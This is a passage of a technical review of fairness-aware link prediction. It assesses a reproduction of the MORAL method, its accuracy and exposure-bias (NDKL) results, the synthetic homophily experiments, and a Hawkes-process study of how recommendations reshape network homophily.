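In August 2026, Oldenburg and colleagues published a reproduction of MORAL. The original code calculated the target mix from node labels instead of pair types. It also computed the parity gap from one node's sensitive attribute instead of both nodes', and merged the lists using raw counts instead of the shares the method requires. The code for NDKL and for splitting the data was missing. The MORAL team supplied an NDKL program, but it differed from the team's own definition, so Oldenburg and colleagues rewrote it.

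The corrections changed some results greatly. DetConstSort, a re-ranking method that enforces group quotas, originally found no real links among its top 1,000 suggestions on Facebook, but 97% were real in the reproduction. The table shows precision among the top 1,000 suggestions, with NDKL in brackets.

| Method | Facebook | NBA | Pokec-n | Pokec-z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwalk | 0.92 (0.02) | 0.53 (0.03) | 1.00 (0.03) | 1.00 (0.03) |
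| DetConstSort | 0.97 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.01) | 1.00 (0.02) | 1.00 (0.03) |
| MORAL | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.75 (0.01) | 1.00 (0.01) | 1.00 (0.01) |

MORAL has the lowest NDKL or ties for it, as its design guarantees. On Facebook, about four fifths of its NDKL comes from the first suggestion alone. Oldenburg and colleagues conclude that MORAL reduces exposure bias with minimal loss of accuracy. The reduction in bias has good support, since merging the lists by MORAL's rule instead of by score reduced NDKL by 67% on average with the same predictors. But the loss of accuracy is unknown, because they report neither the precision before this step nor results for an ordinary link predictor without debiasing.

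Precision in the top 1,000 is perfect on Pokec, so it cannot show whether debiasing reduces accuracy. Pokec-n has about 362,000 friendships, so even a tenth of them would give a model more than 36,000 real links from which to find 1,000 easy ones. Measures that cover the whole ranking are more informative. In the original study, average precision over the full Pokec-n list was 0.86 for Fairwalk and only 0.63 for UGE, well below their scores for the top 1,000.

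Another problem with the Pokec-z results is that two tables in the reproduction seem to group users by different attributes. In one, 5% of friendships join different groups, which fits region, while the other gives an attribute homophily of 0.45, which fits gender.

### Attribute homophily in synthetic rankings

Oldenburg and colleagues also tested MORAL on artificial networks of 1,000 nodes. They varied the homophily of the majority and the minority separately, from 0 to 1, and the minority's share of nodes from 5% to 50%. NDKL was highest when overall attribute homophily was about 0.6, and precision tended to fall as homophily rose.

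They attribute the peak to the more varied rankings that networks with medium homophily offer. Since MORAL's sequence of pair types depends only on the target mix, the peak probably has a mostly arithmetic cause. A short list can match a lopsided mix quite well with just the most common type, but it needs several suggestions to match an even mix. If the two groups have equally many internal links, the three pair types are equally common at a homophily of 0.67. If links within the minority are negligible, the other two types are equally common at 0.50. The peak near 0.6 is about what this arithmetic predicts, and it may not apply to other link predictors.

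The fall in precision is more relevant to the accuracy lost to debiasing, but it is also specific to MORAL. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that high homophily leaves some of MORAL's predictors with little training data. With two equal groups and a homophily of 0.9, only a tenth of the training edges connect the two groups. An ordinary model would not have this problem because it would learn from all edges at once.

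Scarce data can hardly be the whole explanation, though, because rare types also make up few of the suggestions. In this example, mixed pairs are only a tenth of the list, while each of the two same-group predictors trains on 45% of the edges, up from 25% at a homophily of 0.5.

The node features were random noise, so the model could learn only from the edges. In a real network, users' profiles or the words in a paper's abstract might make up for scarce edges. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that the noise explains why precision was much lower than on real data.

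The choice of test pairs also removes the main reason to expect parity to reduce accuracy. Oldenburg and colleagues sampled unconnected pairs so that each type of pair made up the same share of them as of the real links. Same-group pairs in the test set are therefore no more likely than mixed pairs to be real links, whatever the homophily. A perfect predictor would satisfy dyadic parity exactly, so the minimum error at parity is zero. The experiment therefore cannot show whether parity reduces accuracy more when homophily is higher. Testing that would require random unconnected pairs and an untreated model for each network.

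### Homophily that recommendations create

All these experiments treat homophily as a fixed property of the network. On a social platform, link predictions can change it, because people accept some of the suggestions and the platform later trains on the result. *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* models this feedback with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of similar events. In the version used for the experiments, the rate of new links between groups $i$ and $j$ is

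$$\lambda_{ij}(t)=\mu_{ij}+\alpha_{ij}\sum_{t'<t}e^{-\beta(t-t')},$$

where the sum covers earlier links between the same two groups. The constant $\mu_{ij}$ stands for people's own tendencies, $\alpha_{ij}$ for reinforcement by the network and its algorithms, and $\beta$ for how quickly the reinforcement fades. The share of the total rate that falls within groups shows how homophilous new links are at present. Ordinary homophily counts all past links equally and therefore reacts slowly when an algorithm changes.

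The experiment starts with a simulated network of three groups that grows without recommendations. A link predictor then begins to suggest links. The table shows averages over ten runs, first with a model that never changes and then with one that retrains halfway through.

| Model | AUC | Links within groups, fixed → retrained | Parity gap, fixed → retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, untreated | 0.84 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.37 → 0.43 |
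| node2vec, untreated | 0.85 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| CrossWalk | 0.84 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 0.35 → 0.43 |
| UGE | 0.86 | 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.24 → 0.31 |
| DeBayes | 0.85 | 0.64 → 0.63 | 0.18 → 0.18 |
| FairDrop | 0.84 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.17 → 0.17 |

The methods' AUCs are all within 0.02 of each other, so debiasing does not seem to reduce accuracy here. A second set of scores, labelled only "AUC 1", varies more, from 0.84 for FairDrop to 0.97 for GCN. If these scores describe the network after the recommendations have taken effect, GCN may score so well partly because its own recommendations have made new links easier to predict.

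How much debiasing appears to help again depends on which untreated model is used for comparison. DeBayes and FairDrop halved the parity gap relative to GCN, but untreated node2vec nearly halved it too. CrossWalk, although a debiasing method, produced a much more segregated network than node2vec did.

Retraining GCN raised the share of new links formed within groups from 0.75 to 0.80, while the share fell slightly with FairDrop and DeBayes. A platform that waits to debias may therefore lose more accuracy when it does, partly because of its own earlier recommendations. If the three groups are equal in size and a balanced test set uses random unconnected pairs, the earlier formula gives a minimum error at exact parity of about 21% for links formed under the retrained GCN and about 13% for links formed under the retrained FairDrop.
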